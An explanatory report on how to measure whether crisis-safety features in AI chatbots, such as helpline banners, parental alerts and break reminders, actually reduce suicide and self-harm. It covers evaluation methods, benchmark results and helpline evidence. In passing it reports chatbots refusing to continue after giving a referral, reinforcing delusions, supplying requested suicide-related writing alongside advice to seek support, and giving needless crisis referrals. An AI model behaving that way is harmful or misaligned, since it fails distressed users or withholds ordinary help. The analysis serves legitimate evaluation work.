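# Measuring whether safety features in AI products reduce real-world harm

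## Protection features in AI products and the question of whether they work

Protection features are the parts of an AI product meant to keep users from harm. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI now have several. A crisis redirect is a message or banner that points a user in distress to a helpline or other human help. An alert notifies someone other than the user, such as a parent or a chosen contact. Other features warn users who are about to share something private, or suggest a break after a long session. Many of these features arrived in 2025 and 2026, while families were suing AI companies over suicides that followed long exchanges with chatbots.

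A protection feature works if people come to less harm with it than they would have without it. Companies publish a fair amount about how their systems detect and respond to distress, but very little about whether those systems reduce harm. That is hard to measure, partly because of how the features operate and who sees them.

### Crisis redirects

ChatGPT's basic referral appears in the model's own replies. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company trained the model to refer users who express suicidal intent to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and an international directory of helplines elsewhere. The app can also display a separate "Help is available" message with local helpline details.

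Claude's banner comes instead from a classifier, a small AI model that Anthropic runs to scan conversations as they happen for moments when further help might be useful. It flags possible suicidal thoughts, and also fiction that centres on suicide or self-harm. The banner then offers a chat with a trained person, a helpline number or other local services, all from ThroughLine, whose directory covers more than 170 countries. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the user can dismiss the banner and that, once shown, it does not reappear for about two hours. The banner may also link to a five-minute safety plan from the nonprofit Koko, in which people list their own warning signs, ways of coping and people to call. Neither Koko nor the helplines receive anything from the conversation, which protects the user but leaves no ready record linking a banner to a call.

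Because Claude's banner comes from a separate detection system, Anthropic could switch the banner off for some users without changing the model's replies. A similar test of ChatGPT's on-screen message would measure only what the message adds to a chatbot that already recommends 988.

*Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot* (Tolomia, 2026) reported in April that Gemini shows a general help module when a conversation touches on mental health without signs of an immediate crisis, and a "one-touch" card for calling, texting or chatting with a hotline when there are signs of a suicidal crisis. Once the user engages with the card, it stays on screen for the rest of the conversation, although Engadget's *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards* noted that users can dismiss it.

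AI products also differ in how they reply around these redirects. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), written for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, compared company policies as of February 2026. Nearly all the companies offered crisis resources, but some models then refused to continue, while ChatGPT would go on with sympathy and calming exercises. A redirect that ends the conversation may well have a different effect from one that doesn't, even if both give the same phone number.

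### Alerts to parents and chosen contacts

OpenAI introduced parental notifications in ChatGPT in September 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing parental controls*, 2025). Either the parent or the teenager can invite the other to link accounts, and the other must accept. Automated systems then look for signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, and a small team of trained reviewers examines what the systems flag. If the reviewers see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push notification, unless the parent has opted out. Teenagers can unlink their accounts, but the parent is notified. Parents cannot read the chats (TechRepublic, *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*).

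In July 2026, OpenAI widened the triggers to include cases where it deactivates a linked teenager's account over violent threats or acts, according to its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). An update from the same month to the Finnish edition of its parental-controls page, *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta*, excludes fiction, gaming and general anger from these wider notices. Claude's banner, by contrast, can appear in response to a short story. This difference makes sense because an unneeded message to a parent can do much more harm than an unneeded banner, which the user can dismiss with a tap.

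OpenAI added a version for adults in May 2026. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a user nominates one adult, who must accept within a week. If the monitoring systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Human reviewers then assess the case, aiming to take less than an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short notice by email, text or in-app message, with the general reason and a link to advice but no transcript. The warning to the user may prompt some users to call their contact before any notice is sent, and a study that counted only notices would miss those calls.

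Trusted Contact can only help people who have set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that its reporter, the reporter's editor and several other ChatGPT users they asked had never been told about it. A producer who opened a new account was not told about it either, and when she asked, the chatbot at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. In September 2026 the feature did not yet work in voice conversations.

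In February 2026 Instagram announced that it would tell parents enrolled in its supervision programme when their teenager repeatedly searched for terms associated with suicide or self-harm, according to PBS News' *Instagram says it will notify parents if teens repeatedly search for terms* (2026). In July Meta extended the alerts to conversations with its chatbot. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada as the first countries, with the rest of the world to follow by the end of the year. Vikhyat's *Meta AI can now alert parents when teens discuss self-harm* reports that a human reviews each alert before it goes out. Again, only families who have turned on supervision receive them.

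### Break reminders and teen accounts

Break reminders address long use, whether or not the user shows distress. The idea for ChatGPT's reminder came from a study of heavy users by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and that the company didn't act on the suggestion for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users. Since July 2026, teenagers in long sessions have received the reminders more often than before.

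In August 2026 OpenAI combined its protections for minors in one product. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The version has stricter content rules, break reminders and a caution against uploading sensitive images. At launch, OpenAI also added eating disorders to the concerns that can trigger an alert to a linked parent. Because placement is automatic, most of these protections work without anyone signing up, though parental alerts still require linked accounts. The change also creates a problem for evaluators, because if teenagers fare better or worse after August 2026, any part of the package could be the cause.

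Other companies exclude minors from a product or some of its features. Anthropic requires users of Claude to be 18 or over and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, had already added a helpline pop-up and a notice after an hour of use when it closed open-ended chat to users under 18 in November 2025.

### How many people write about suicide

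The usual figure for the scale of suicide risk among ChatGPT users comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In October 2025, the company estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The second definition is looser, so dividing one number by the other doesn't show how many messages such a person sends.

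NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) applied the 0.15% estimate to the 900 million users that OpenAI cites and arrived at more than 1.35 million people a week. The estimate dated from October 2025 but was still the one in use.

OpenAI called its analysis initial and warned that the numbers could change materially as its definitions and methods develop. The figure is based on what people type in a week and is not a count of people in danger. It leaves out anyone who hides the thought, and it can include people whose words look worse than their situation. The same person may also appear in several weeks, so multiplying by 52 does not give a yearly total.

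### From a message to an averted harm

A crisis redirect prevents harm only if a series of steps all succeed. The user must first write something that shows the risk. A classifier then gives the message or the account a classifier score, which expresses how likely it is to signal risk, and a rule compares that score with a threshold, the score at which the feature is triggered. For some features, a human reviewer makes the final decision. Once the redirect appears, the user must read it and contact someone who gives help, and that help must prevent a harm that would otherwise have happened.

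Saltz and Leibowicz describe a long-standing model from psychiatry, the Goldberg–Huxley model, in which people pass through a series of filters between distress and treatment (recognition, disclosure, referral and access), and some drop out at each one.

The table illustrates the chain with invented rates. The example starts with 100,000 chatbot users in a suicidal crisis, 4% of whom (4,000 people) would come to serious harm without the feature.

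| Link in the chain | Share who pass | People left |
|---|---|---|
| User writes something that shows the risk | 50% | 50,000 |
| Classifier score reaches the threshold | 80% | 40,000 |
| Rule or reviewer lets the message through | 80% | 32,000 |
| Message appears on the screen | 75% | 24,000 |
| User reads it | 50% | 12,000 |
| User contacts someone | 10% | 1,200 |
| The contact leads to real help | 75% | 900 |
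| User would otherwise have come to harm | 4% | 36 |
| Help averts the harm | 25% | 9 |

Although most of these rates look respectable, the feature averts only 9 harms out of 4,000. A classifier that missed nobody would raise that number to about 11, while getting 30% of readers to contact someone, instead of 10%, would raise it to 27.

The table is based on the assumptions that the 1,200 people who reach out are at the same risk as everyone else and that none of them would have found help alone. If the people who follow a banner's advice are mostly those who would have called a friend that evening anyway, the true effect is smaller than 9. The table may also understate the benefit, since a person might read the message, contact no one, and still feel less alone.

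The real rates are mostly unknown, but there is evidence that protection features miss people at every stage. Some people never write anything that reveals their risk. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many hide suicidal thoughts because they fear forced hospital treatment. Others reveal the risk only gradually, so OpenAI now has ChatGPT use short safety summaries from earlier in the conversation and from previous conversations when it assesses a new message.

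Classifiers miss some harmful content and flag some users who are in no danger. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that harmful content had got past its blocks, usually because a classifier rated it as less severe than it was. Lowering the threshold catches more of these cases but also produces more false alarms, which can outnumber the correct ones when the condition is rare. Among a million weekly users, 1,500 would show signs of suicidal planning or intent, based on OpenAI's figure of 0.15%. A classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 incorrectly, so about seven in eight of those who saw the banner would not be the people it is meant for. OpenAI makes the same point with a comparison to medical tests for rare diseases.

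When a protection relies on a human decision, speed and staffing matter. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team unable to keep up with the disturbing content it reviews, and Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report of alerts that never reached parents. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* notes that outsiders cannot see how many families have linked accounts, how long a notice takes to arrive, or how often the system fails to send one when it should.

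The last steps between a safety feature and reduced harm happen outside the product. NPR reported on a 29-year-old woman who confided in ChatGPT for months and died by suicide in early 2025. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Clinicians have reason to doubt that a phone number is enough. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a "warm handoff", where one provider personally introduces the patient to the next, worked significantly better than an electronic referral. A banner resembles the electronic referral. Google's one-touch card removes some of the effort, but the user still has to start the conversation with a stranger.

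### Four questions that need different evidence

Claims that a protection feature "works" can refer to quite different parts of this chain.

- Does it fire when it should? Answering this takes a set of conversations that experts have labelled, so that someone can count the misses and the false alarms. Most company testing is of this kind.
- Does it reach people? A perfectly accurate alert reaches nobody if the account has no linked parent, and a text banner is no use to someone who is speaking to the app. The number needed is the share of people at risk for whom the feature is switched on and visible.
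- Do they act on it? Companies can count taps on a helpline link. A tap is a proxy outcome, something easier to measure that stands in for harm, and it records neither whether a call followed nor how the call went.
- Are they better off than they would have been? This requires information about people's lives after the chat, and a comparison with similar people who did not get the feature.

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the next. A company could halve the number of cases its feature misses and change nothing for users if hardly anyone reads the message. A crude feature that triggers too often might still do good if many of the people who see its message call someone.

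### What would have happened anyway

Answering the last of those questions requires comparing what happened to people who had the feature with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without it. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, because each person either saw the message or did not. Evaluators therefore have to use a substitute, and the two most readily available ones are both bad.

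One possible comparison is with the same people before they saw the crisis redirect. But users see a redirect when they are at their worst, and people at their worst tend to improve regardless, an effect called regression to the mean. The effect is strong here because suicidal crises come and go. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people can move towards crisis and back towards stability within a single conversation. They also quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that even among people at high risk, only three or four in a hundred die by suicide over the next couple of years. Nearly everyone who sees a crisis redirect would therefore survive with or without it.

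The other group never saw the redirect because nothing they wrote suggested a crisis, so they were at lower risk from the start. This is selection, because the feature is shown to the
people most likely to come to harm.

An invented example shows both errors. A chatbot has 10,000 users. In any given week, each of the 1,000 users with hard lives has a 20% chance of being in crisis, and each of the other 9,000 has a 1% chance. Every user in crisis sees a banner, but the banner has no effect.

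In the first week, 200 people from the troubled group and 90 from the rest are in crisis, so 290 see the banner. A week later, 20% of the 200 and 1% of the 90 are in crisis, or about 41 people. A before-and-after report could truthfully state that 86% of the users who saw the banner were no longer in crisis the following week.

The 9,710 users who saw no banner include 800 troubled users and 8,910 others. In the second week, about 249 people in this group, or 2.6%, are in crisis, compared with 14% of those who saw the banner. On this comparison, the banner appears to make a crisis more than five times as likely.

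The same useless banner therefore looks very effective on one reading and harmful on the other. Real crises often last longer than a week, which would make the apparent recovery smaller but not remove it. Adjusting for known differences between users would help with selection, but only as far as the company knows who belongs to the troubled group, and a chatbot company seldom knows about past suicide attempts, the strongest predictor of suicide. If the company had instead randomly withheld the banner from half of the 290, a week later it would have found about 20 people in crisis in each half, and therefore no effect.

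## What tests and company figures show so far

Almost none of the published evidence comes from a comparison like that. Researchers mostly write messages that express distress, send them to a chatbot and grade the replies. An advocacy group has tested the features in the live product, and OpenAI has released a few figures on how real users respond to them.

### Scripted tests of chatbot replies

*Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviews 29 papers, about half of them preprints, selected from 1,042 screened for the period January 2020 to December 2025. Twenty were purely audits, in which researchers send a chatbot messages disclosing suicidal thoughts and assess its replies. The chatbots generally did well on empathy and support. They did worst when the risk was moderate or the disclosure ambiguous, and they often took several turns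 to mention a crisis service. Kelly and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time and measure clinical outcomes, which audits can't do because they involve no patients.

Newer tests use longer conversations. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes one by the company Mpathic, for which 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. The six major models tested mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when signs of risk were subtle or emerged slowly.

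Clinicians cannot read thousands of conversations every time a company changes its model, so some groups have one AI model play the user and another grade the chatbot. This method is useful only if the AI grader agrees with clinicians. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked this for VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. They all work at the mental-health company Spring Health, which also employs the clinicians who did the rating.

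Clinicians wrote ten user profiles, which ranged from no suicide risk to immediate risk and from guarded to open. AI models played these users in 90 conversations of up to 20 turns, 30 each with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians read each conversation and rated the chatbot on whether it detected the risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human care, kept the conversation supportive and respected the limits of an AI. For each of these five points, they judged whether the chatbot had done well, fallen short in a way unlikely to hurt anyone, or put the user at serious risk, or they marked the point as not applicable. An AI grader then applied the same rubric.

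The study measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and the AI grader scored 0.81 against their consensus. Both scores are above 0.70, the study's threshold for reliable agreement.

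So the AI grader can replace the clinicians, at least on conversations like these, but its ratings rest on the same assumptions as theirs. A chatbot gets the top rating for guiding users to human care if it gives specific crisis resources and encourages professional help, whether or not a real person would act on the advice. The clinicians also gave mixed ratings for how realistic the simulated users were.

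*35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports results from DistressBench, a test by the AI company Scale AI. In about 35% of the test conversations, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised the user's distress but offered no resource such as a helpline. The problem was worst in conversations of several turns, where the models tended to offer sympathy instead. The 35% is a share of conversations, although the article's headline presents it as a share of chatbots.

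Any percentage of this kind depends on the mix of conversations in the test. In an invented example, a chatbot omits the referral in 10% of single-message tests and 60% of long conversations. A test with equal numbers of each would give a failure rate of 35%. If only one in ten real conversations about distress is long, the rate in actual use would be 15%. The lower rate might not be reassuring, because the people in long conversations may be at greatest risk.

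Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, tried to make its simulated users more realistic by using anonymised patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic found in users' chats. The companies did not share the chats themselves. In August 2026, Transluce published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of AI models. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they steered users towards human support more often than older models did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

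Good and bad advice increasingly appear in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and then supply the suicide-related writing the user requested, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). A test that counted only helpline mentions would score that reply as a success.

Most evaluators test models through the developer interface, or API, which connects programs directly to a model, rather than through the consumer app. Transluce, which had special access to compare the two, found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from their resource banners. Tests through the API cannot assess those banners, alerts or break reminders.

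OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) points out that most evaluations also concentrate on emergencies. OpenAI built the benchmark with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts to cover a wider range of conversations, including those about everyday stress and difficult relationships. This fills a gap in the testing of replies, but like earlier tests, it does not study people in distress themselves.

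### The same prompts before and after a launch

Testing the live product gets closer to what users see. Testers for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) sent more than 4,000 prompts through ordinary ChatGPT accounts, about half before OpenAI launched its teen version on 18 August 2026 and half after.

The first round of testing ran from 13 July to 17 August on paid accounts. Some accounts had a stated age of 13 and a linked parent, and others had a stated age of 17 and no linked parent. The second round ran from 25 August to 28 September and added free accounts and other ages. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. In both rounds, the testers sent these 201 prompts from linked accounts with a stated age of 13 and recorded what the replies contained.

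| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis helpline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of the three above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The group's headline finding was that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, because 26% of the later replies offered none of the three resources. But advice to talk to a trusted adult did not count as a referral, and ChatGPT gave that advice more often after the launch. The test did not measure whether a 13-year-old is safer with a helpline number or with a push towards a parent. The share of replies with a referral fell from 77% to 74%, a difference of about six replies out of 201. That could be due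 to chance, since a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next.

The ten-point fall in helpline mentions is harder to dismiss, but it combines large changes in opposite directions. The share of replies that named a helpline fell from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. The overall result therefore depends on how many prompts of each kind the testers sent. If teenagers wrote only about depression and substance use, with four messages about depression for every one about substance use, the overall share would fall from about 51% to 14% at these rates. With the proportions reversed, it would rise from about 16% to 47%.

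Fried (2026) reported in *Not safe for kids* that OpenAI objected, saying its own larger-scale data showed an increase in helpline resources displayed to users under 18 during the same period. Both findings could be true. Common Sense Media calculated the share of fixed prompts that led to a helpline. If OpenAI counted displays, its number would also rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT, more of them wrote about distress, or its age-prediction system moved more accounts into the under-18 group. A rate would be more useful, such as helpline displays per 1,000 conversations that clinicians judged to need them.

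More referrals are not always better. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the clinical experts judged that none of the prompts needed one. Common Sense Media warns that teenagers who keep seeing unneeded referrals may have stopped reading them by the time they need one.

Using the same prompts in both rounds avoids the two errors in the banner example, because no user recovers between rounds and the feature doesn't go to a riskier group. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the teen version, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and late September, as Common Sense Media acknowledges.

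More importantly, the test measures what ChatGPT does, not what happens to teenagers. Testers playing a character keep disclosing because they are instructed to. A real teenager might stop reading or go and find her mother, and neither reaction would appear in the data. The test therefore can't show whether the changes in ChatGPT's replies after the launch helped or harmed teenagers overall. The later replies were about half as long on average but harder to read. Nearly all the earlier replies to the 201 prompts contained a question, often a check on the user's safety, but only 13% of the later ones did. The shorter text might help a frightened teenager, but without the questions a danger might go undiscovered.

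The testers also checked whether the protections reach teenagers who register as adults. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts with a stated age of 19, mentioning things like middle-school homework and sometimes saying they were 13. ChatGPT never moved the accounts into the teen version. According to Fried, OpenAI says that its system can take up to two weeks to estimate an age and that users get some extra content protections in the meantime. A seven-day test is therefore too short to tell whether the system failed or needed more time, though two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old in crisis to go without the full protections.

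### The dispute over parental alerts

To test parental alerts, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen free accounts for fictional teenagers and linked each one to a parent account. The testers played four characters: one who was suicidal, one who was self-harming and two who had eating disorders. No alert arrived, although all four characters disclosed their problems explicitly in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour.

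The longer rounds of testing did produce four alerts. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from one linked account, including 541 that the psychiatrists thought warranted a crisis resource. The parent account received two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, including 251 that warranted a resource. These also led to two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the relevant topic. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how serious a single conversation is.

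When OpenAI reviewed the draft, it told the group that alerts start to work about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. The company needs that time for identity checks to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Its commitment to send alerts within an hour applies only once the link is complete. In a statement carried by ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI said most of the testing may have finished before parental controls were active, which would make the findings inaccurate. ABC News also reported that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

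Common Sense Media rechecked its accounts, found that some of the links had been less than three hours old and others older, and stood by its conclusion.

That answers only part of the objection. The accounts with newer links can't be used to judge how well alerts work once they are active, so they shouldn't count in the test, and the assessment doesn't give the number that would remain. If it was six, a system that sent an alert in a third of such conversations would still send no alerts for any of the six about 9% of the time. Six accounts without an alert would be strong evidence against a reliable system, but weaker evidence against one that works only some of the time.

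The explanation about account history is also uncertain. The accounts that led to alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations, but they were also paid accounts, and their links were presumably much older. Testers could isolate the effect of history by using only free accounts, linking them all well in advance, and giving half of them a history of sensitive conversations and the rest a history of homework questions, then sending the same disclosure from every account. OpenAI's own explanation means that a family that links accounts during a crisis could go several hours without alerts.

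### OpenAI's figures on response quality

OpenAI published its best-known figures on the quality of ChatGPT's replies in October 2025, in the same post as the 0.15% estimate. The company said that an update to the default model had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour, depending on the category. For suicide and self-harm, it estimated a 65% reduction in such responses in real traffic. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations on this topic found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. In an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5.

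In the automated test, acceptable answers rose by 14 percentage points, which means unacceptable ones fell by 61%, from 23% to 9%. The 65% reduction estimated for real traffic came without a starting rate, so readers can't tell how many replies improved. If 10% of the relevant replies had fallen short before the update, a 65% reduction would improve 6,500 in every 100,000, compared with 650 if only 1% had.

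OpenAI also wrote the standard for a desired reply, and the clinicians who applied it agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Even so, fewer undesired replies are probably better evidence of protection than more helpline mentions, because a bad reply can do harm directly, for instance by encouraging suicide. The benefit depends on which replies changed. Preventing a reply that endorses suicide matters far more than adding a missing phone number to a kind reply, but both can count equally in a single percentage.

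### The break-reminder figure

On 7 October 2026, the same day Common Sense Media's assessment came out, OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the main figures. Teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight. In nearly half of their conversations where a break reminder appeared, they took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI offered this as a sign that its measures were working.

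The report also says that users with access to the teen version sent more education-related messages. That version launched in mid-August, around the time American schools reopen. If OpenAI compared messages before and after the launch, the start of the school year alone could explain the increase.

The break-reminder figure has a similar weakness. It is about real teenagers, which is an advantage over the scripted tests, but it doesn't show how many of them stopped because of the reminder. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that the reminder appears after 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period. By then, some teenagers will be about to stop anyway because they have nearly finished their homework or are going to bed.

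As an invented example, suppose the exact figure is 48%, and that 45% of equally long sessions without a reminder also pause or end within five minutes. Of 1,000 sessions with a reminder, 480 would pause or end in that time, but 450 would have done so anyway. The reminder is responsible for the other 30, so its effect is 3 percentage points. If fewer sessions would have paused or ended anyway, the same 48% would reflect a larger effect.

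| Would have stopped without a reminder | Stopped after a reminder | Effect of the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | 28 points more stop |
| 45% | 48% | 3 points more stop |
| 55% | 48% | 7 points fewer stop |

A message could prolong a session, as in the last row, by drawing a teenager's attention back to a chat that was winding down.

Sessions with a reminder have to be compared with sessions that lasted as long without one. Most teenagers' sessions probably end within minutes, so a comparison with all of them could make a useful reminder seem to keep people online. The time of day would also have to match, because a session that reaches 90 minutes at 11 p.m. is more likely to end soon than one that does so at 5 p.m. A randomised test would balance all these differences by withholding the reminder from some sessions that had just qualified for it. OpenAI already compares versions of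 ChatGPT on live users. Late in a simulated conversation about hearing voices, Common Sense Media's tester was asked to choose between two responses from a new version.

There is also some doubt about what counts as stopping. In nearly 2,000 prompts on the teen version, Common Sense Media's testers saw only two break reminders, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions with almost 400 prompts spread across several chats. The testers suspect that the reminders are tied to individual chats. If so, OpenAI's "nearly half" could include teenagers who closed one chat after a reminder and immediately opened another.

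## Choosing outcomes, including unwanted effects

A teenager who closes one chat and opens another counts as having taken a break, even though she spends her evening the same way. Evaluators of other protection features face the same problem. The easiest events to count happen inside the product soon after the feature appears, but the harms it should prevent happen later and outside the product, and other organisations keep the records.

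### From link taps to deaths

The possible outcomes of a crisis redirect can be ranked by how close they are to the harm itself. Outcomes closer to the harm generally take longer to measure.

| Outcome | Who holds the data | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps on a helpline link | AI company | Seconds | Misses people who dial the number themselves, and includes idle taps |
| Verified helpline contact | Helpline | Hours to days | Most callers are anonymous, so nobody can match them to a redirect |
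| Later distress in chats | AI company | Days to weeks | Silence looks like recovery |
| Surveyed wellbeing or suicidal thoughts | Whoever runs the survey | Weeks to months | People in the worst state are less likely to answer |
| Emergency visits and attempts | Hospitals and health agencies | Months | Many attempts never reach a hospital |
| Deaths | Coroners and statistics offices | Months to years | Very rare, and some suicides enter the records as accidents |

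A company could track helpline contacts, not just taps on its redirect, by giving the redirect a dedicated phone number or chat link. The helpline could then count contacts without learning what anyone had written to the AI. But the count would include people who would have contacted the helpline anyway, and there would be no equivalent count for a group without the redirect. A fair comparison has to count contacts the same way in both groups.

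Measuring distress in later chats usually depends on a classifier, which will miss some of it. *Chatbot Safety*, by the psychiatrist Thomas Insel, describes Slingshot's check of 20,000 conversations with its mental-health chatbot, Ash. An AI judge flagged 800 conversations as high risk, of which Ash's own classifier had caught 456. Clinicians reviewed the rest and found 80 more that were truly high risk. If all 456 were also high risk, the classifier missed about 15% of the high-risk conversations found. Ash had replied appropriately in 77 of the 80 it missed, but a study that used the classifier to count distress would have left out all 80.

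Surveys can underestimate harm because the people at highest risk may be less likely to respond. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* followed 2,000 young people who had called a suicide prevention hotline in China. Within a year, the researchers had lost touch with 344 of them, who were more likely to have reported high suicidal intent when they first called. Of the 1,656 whom the researchers reached, 278, or 16.8%, had carried out a suicidal act. If the rate among the missing callers was twice as high, the rate among all 2,000 would be 19.7%. Similarly, if a redirect annoyed the most distressed users and they ignored a survey as a result, the survey could make the redirect appear to have helped them.

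### When a proxy outcome can stand in for harm

Helpline contact is a proxy outcome, and whether it is a good one depends on how the feature works:

net harm averted = (extra contacts × harm averted per extra contact) + effects by other routes

Researchers can safely use contact as a proxy for reduced harm if they know roughly how much harm each extra contact averts, and if the feature has little effect on harm in other ways. If either condition fails, the proxy is misleading.

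Suppose a redirect appears to 100,000 people and leads to 1,000 extra helpline contacts, and the help averts a serious harm for 1% of those callers, or 10 people. Suppose the redirect also leads 2,000 people to stop confiding in anyone, and 0.6% of them, or 12 people, come to harm as a result. The redirect would then cause more harms than it averts, but a company that measured only helpline contacts would not detect this.

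The amount of harm each contact prevents can also change. A larger button might double the number of calls mainly by attracting people at low risk, and the added calls would then prevent less harm than the original ones.

Stated intention is an even weaker proxy than a tap. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026), a review, includes a Dutch trial with 772 visitors to a suicide prevention website. The trial tested a short message that addressed people's reasons for not contacting the helpline. Those who saw it said they were more likely to contact the helpline later, but they were no more likely to use the link to it (33.1% did, compared with 35.7% of the control group). If the trial had measured only stated intention, the message would have appeared to work.

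Some governments now collect an even worse proxy. Most recent US state laws on chatbots and suicide require operators to report how many users they refer to crisis services, according to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* (Future of Privacy Forum). Lawmakers hope these counts will help them judge whether the safeguards work. But chatbots often miss passive suicidal thoughts, such as vague musings about death, so the counts leave out people who needed a referral. They also include false alarms, so a company could double its referrals without helping anyone else, just by lowering the threshold for making one.

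### Whether helplines reduce harm

There is reasonable evidence that talking to a helpline relieves distress in the short term. Spahn and colleagues found 16 studies of telephone or text-based crisis support, and the results were consistently positive except in one study of a forum where users supported each other. In the largest survey of a US crisis chat, 45% of suicidal users said they felt less suicidal by the end.

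Most research on crisis lines has no comparison group. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies and judged 80% of them to be at high risk of bias. Many studies left out the callers in greatest danger, and those that followed up with callers often lost most of them from the sample. In one Canadian study, the follow-up a week after the call covered only 8.7% of the original sample.

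The best evidence that the conversation itself matters comes from a randomised trial in the same review. Call centres across the US network received suicide-intervention training at different times, and observers who didn't know the callers listened to 1,507 calls. The odds that a caller seemed less suicidal by the end were 1.74 times as high when the counsellor had received the training. Callers calming down by themselves could hardly explain that difference. But the trial compared calls with and without the training, so it doesn't show how much better an ordinary call is than no call.

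Deaths are harder to interpret. A study of older people in Hong Kong found that helpline users died by suicide at 2.6 times the rate of people their age in the general population. This is the selection problem again, because people who call a helpline are already at higher risk. Hoffberg and colleagues rightly do not treat the higher rate as evidence that the helpline failed.

The newest research on deaths concerns the US 988 line, which replaced a ten-digit number in July 2022. In a study published in *JAMA* in April 2026, Vishal Patel and colleagues used earlier trends to forecast how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide without the change. The forecast was 39,901 deaths and the actual number was 35,529, or 11% lower, according to the managed-care journal AJMC (2026). Deaths were down 18.2% in the states where answered calls had increased most and 10.6% in the states with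 the smallest increases.

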